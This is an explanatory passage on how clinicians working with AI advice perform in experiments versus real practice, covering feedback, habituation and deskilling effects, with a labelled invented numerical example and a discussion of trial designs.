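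One reason is that errors planted in experiments are more common than errors in real use. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely makes mistakes. They could therefore accept a larger share of errors at work than in an experiment, even though they accept fewer in total. For example, if 30% of the advice is wrong and clinicians accept half of the wrong advice, they accept 15 errors in 100 cases. If 2% is wrong and they accept 80% of the wrong advice, they accept 1.6.

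Participants in short experiments also have little chance to learn when the AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. In the typical study, participants had one session with 30 cases and were never told the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

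People working with AI tended to do better, relative to the stronger of the two alone, in studies that gave participants feedback. The gap between studies with and without feedback was largest when the AI explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, the average difference between people working with AI and the stronger of the two alone was −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it was +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). Participants may have needed feedback to learn which explanations to trust, but none of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

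Clinicians at work often get poor feedback. A radiologist may not learn for years that a dismissed alarm was an early cancer, and may never learn the outcome if the patient moves to another hospital. Even immediate feedback is not always enough. The doctors who treated an invented disease saw what happened to every patient but still greatly overrated a useless drug.

### The effects of repeated use

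Some people may learn when to trust an AI as they use it, while others may stop checking it or start ignoring its alerts. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reports that only 51 of 274 reviewed randomised trials dealt with such changes. The paper separates four effects. As an example with invented numbers, suppose researchers measure clinicians' accuracy on their 200th case.

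| Clinicians' experience with the AI | Accuracy on the 200th case |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 75% |
| Get it for the first time on this case | 83% |
| Have had it on every case, including this one | 80% |
| Had it on every case until this one | 71% |

The immediate effect of the AI is 83 − 75 = +8 points. The habituation effect, which comes from having used the AI before, is 80 − 83 = −3 points, so the overall effect is +5 points. The skilling effect, the change in clinicians' unaided performance, is 71 − 75 = −4 points.

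A short trial would measure roughly the immediate effect and overstate the lasting benefit. The negative habituation effect may have arisen because clinicians began to accept more wrong advice or because they began to ignore more right advice, and these problems would need different remedies. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing clinicians to find out, but researchers could also measure overreliance and underreliance separately over time.

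Many trials randomly show or hide the AI's advice on each case. The same clinicians then work both with and without it, and using it on one case may change how they handle the next. If half the cases came with advice, and the habituation and skilling effects were half as large as in the example, clinicians would score 81.5% with the AI and 73% without it, a measured benefit of 8.5 points instead of 5.

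Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the AI, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. This would let researchers estimate all four effects, but it would need more participants because only some contribute to each comparison.

### Could clinicians lose their skills?

Clinicians who become worse at working without AI may also become worse at checking it, because checking a diagnosis takes much the same knowledge as making one. AHRQ gives the example of a radiologist who gradually loses the confidence or ability to read scans unaided. It also notes that people remember information better when they produce it themselves. Clinicians who let software write their notes may therefore remember less about a patient and forget a detail that would contradict the AI's advice.

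Evidence on whether AI causes doctors to lose unaided skill is still at an early stage. Wang and Baiocchi cite a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues as one source of the concern, but regard the question as open. Comparing doctors' unaided work before and after a hospital introduces AI cannot settle it, because their patients, workload or colleagues may also have changed. Researchers also need to follow similar doctors who never had the AI.

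Even a real loss of skill would not always outweigh the benefit of using AI. In the invented example, clinicians gain 5 points when the AI is available and lose 4 when it is not, so a hospital's overall accuracy would fall only if the AI was unavailable for more than 5/9 (about 56%) of cases. But this assumes that the loss stays at 4 points. It could grow over time, and trainees who have always worked with AI may never acquire the skill.
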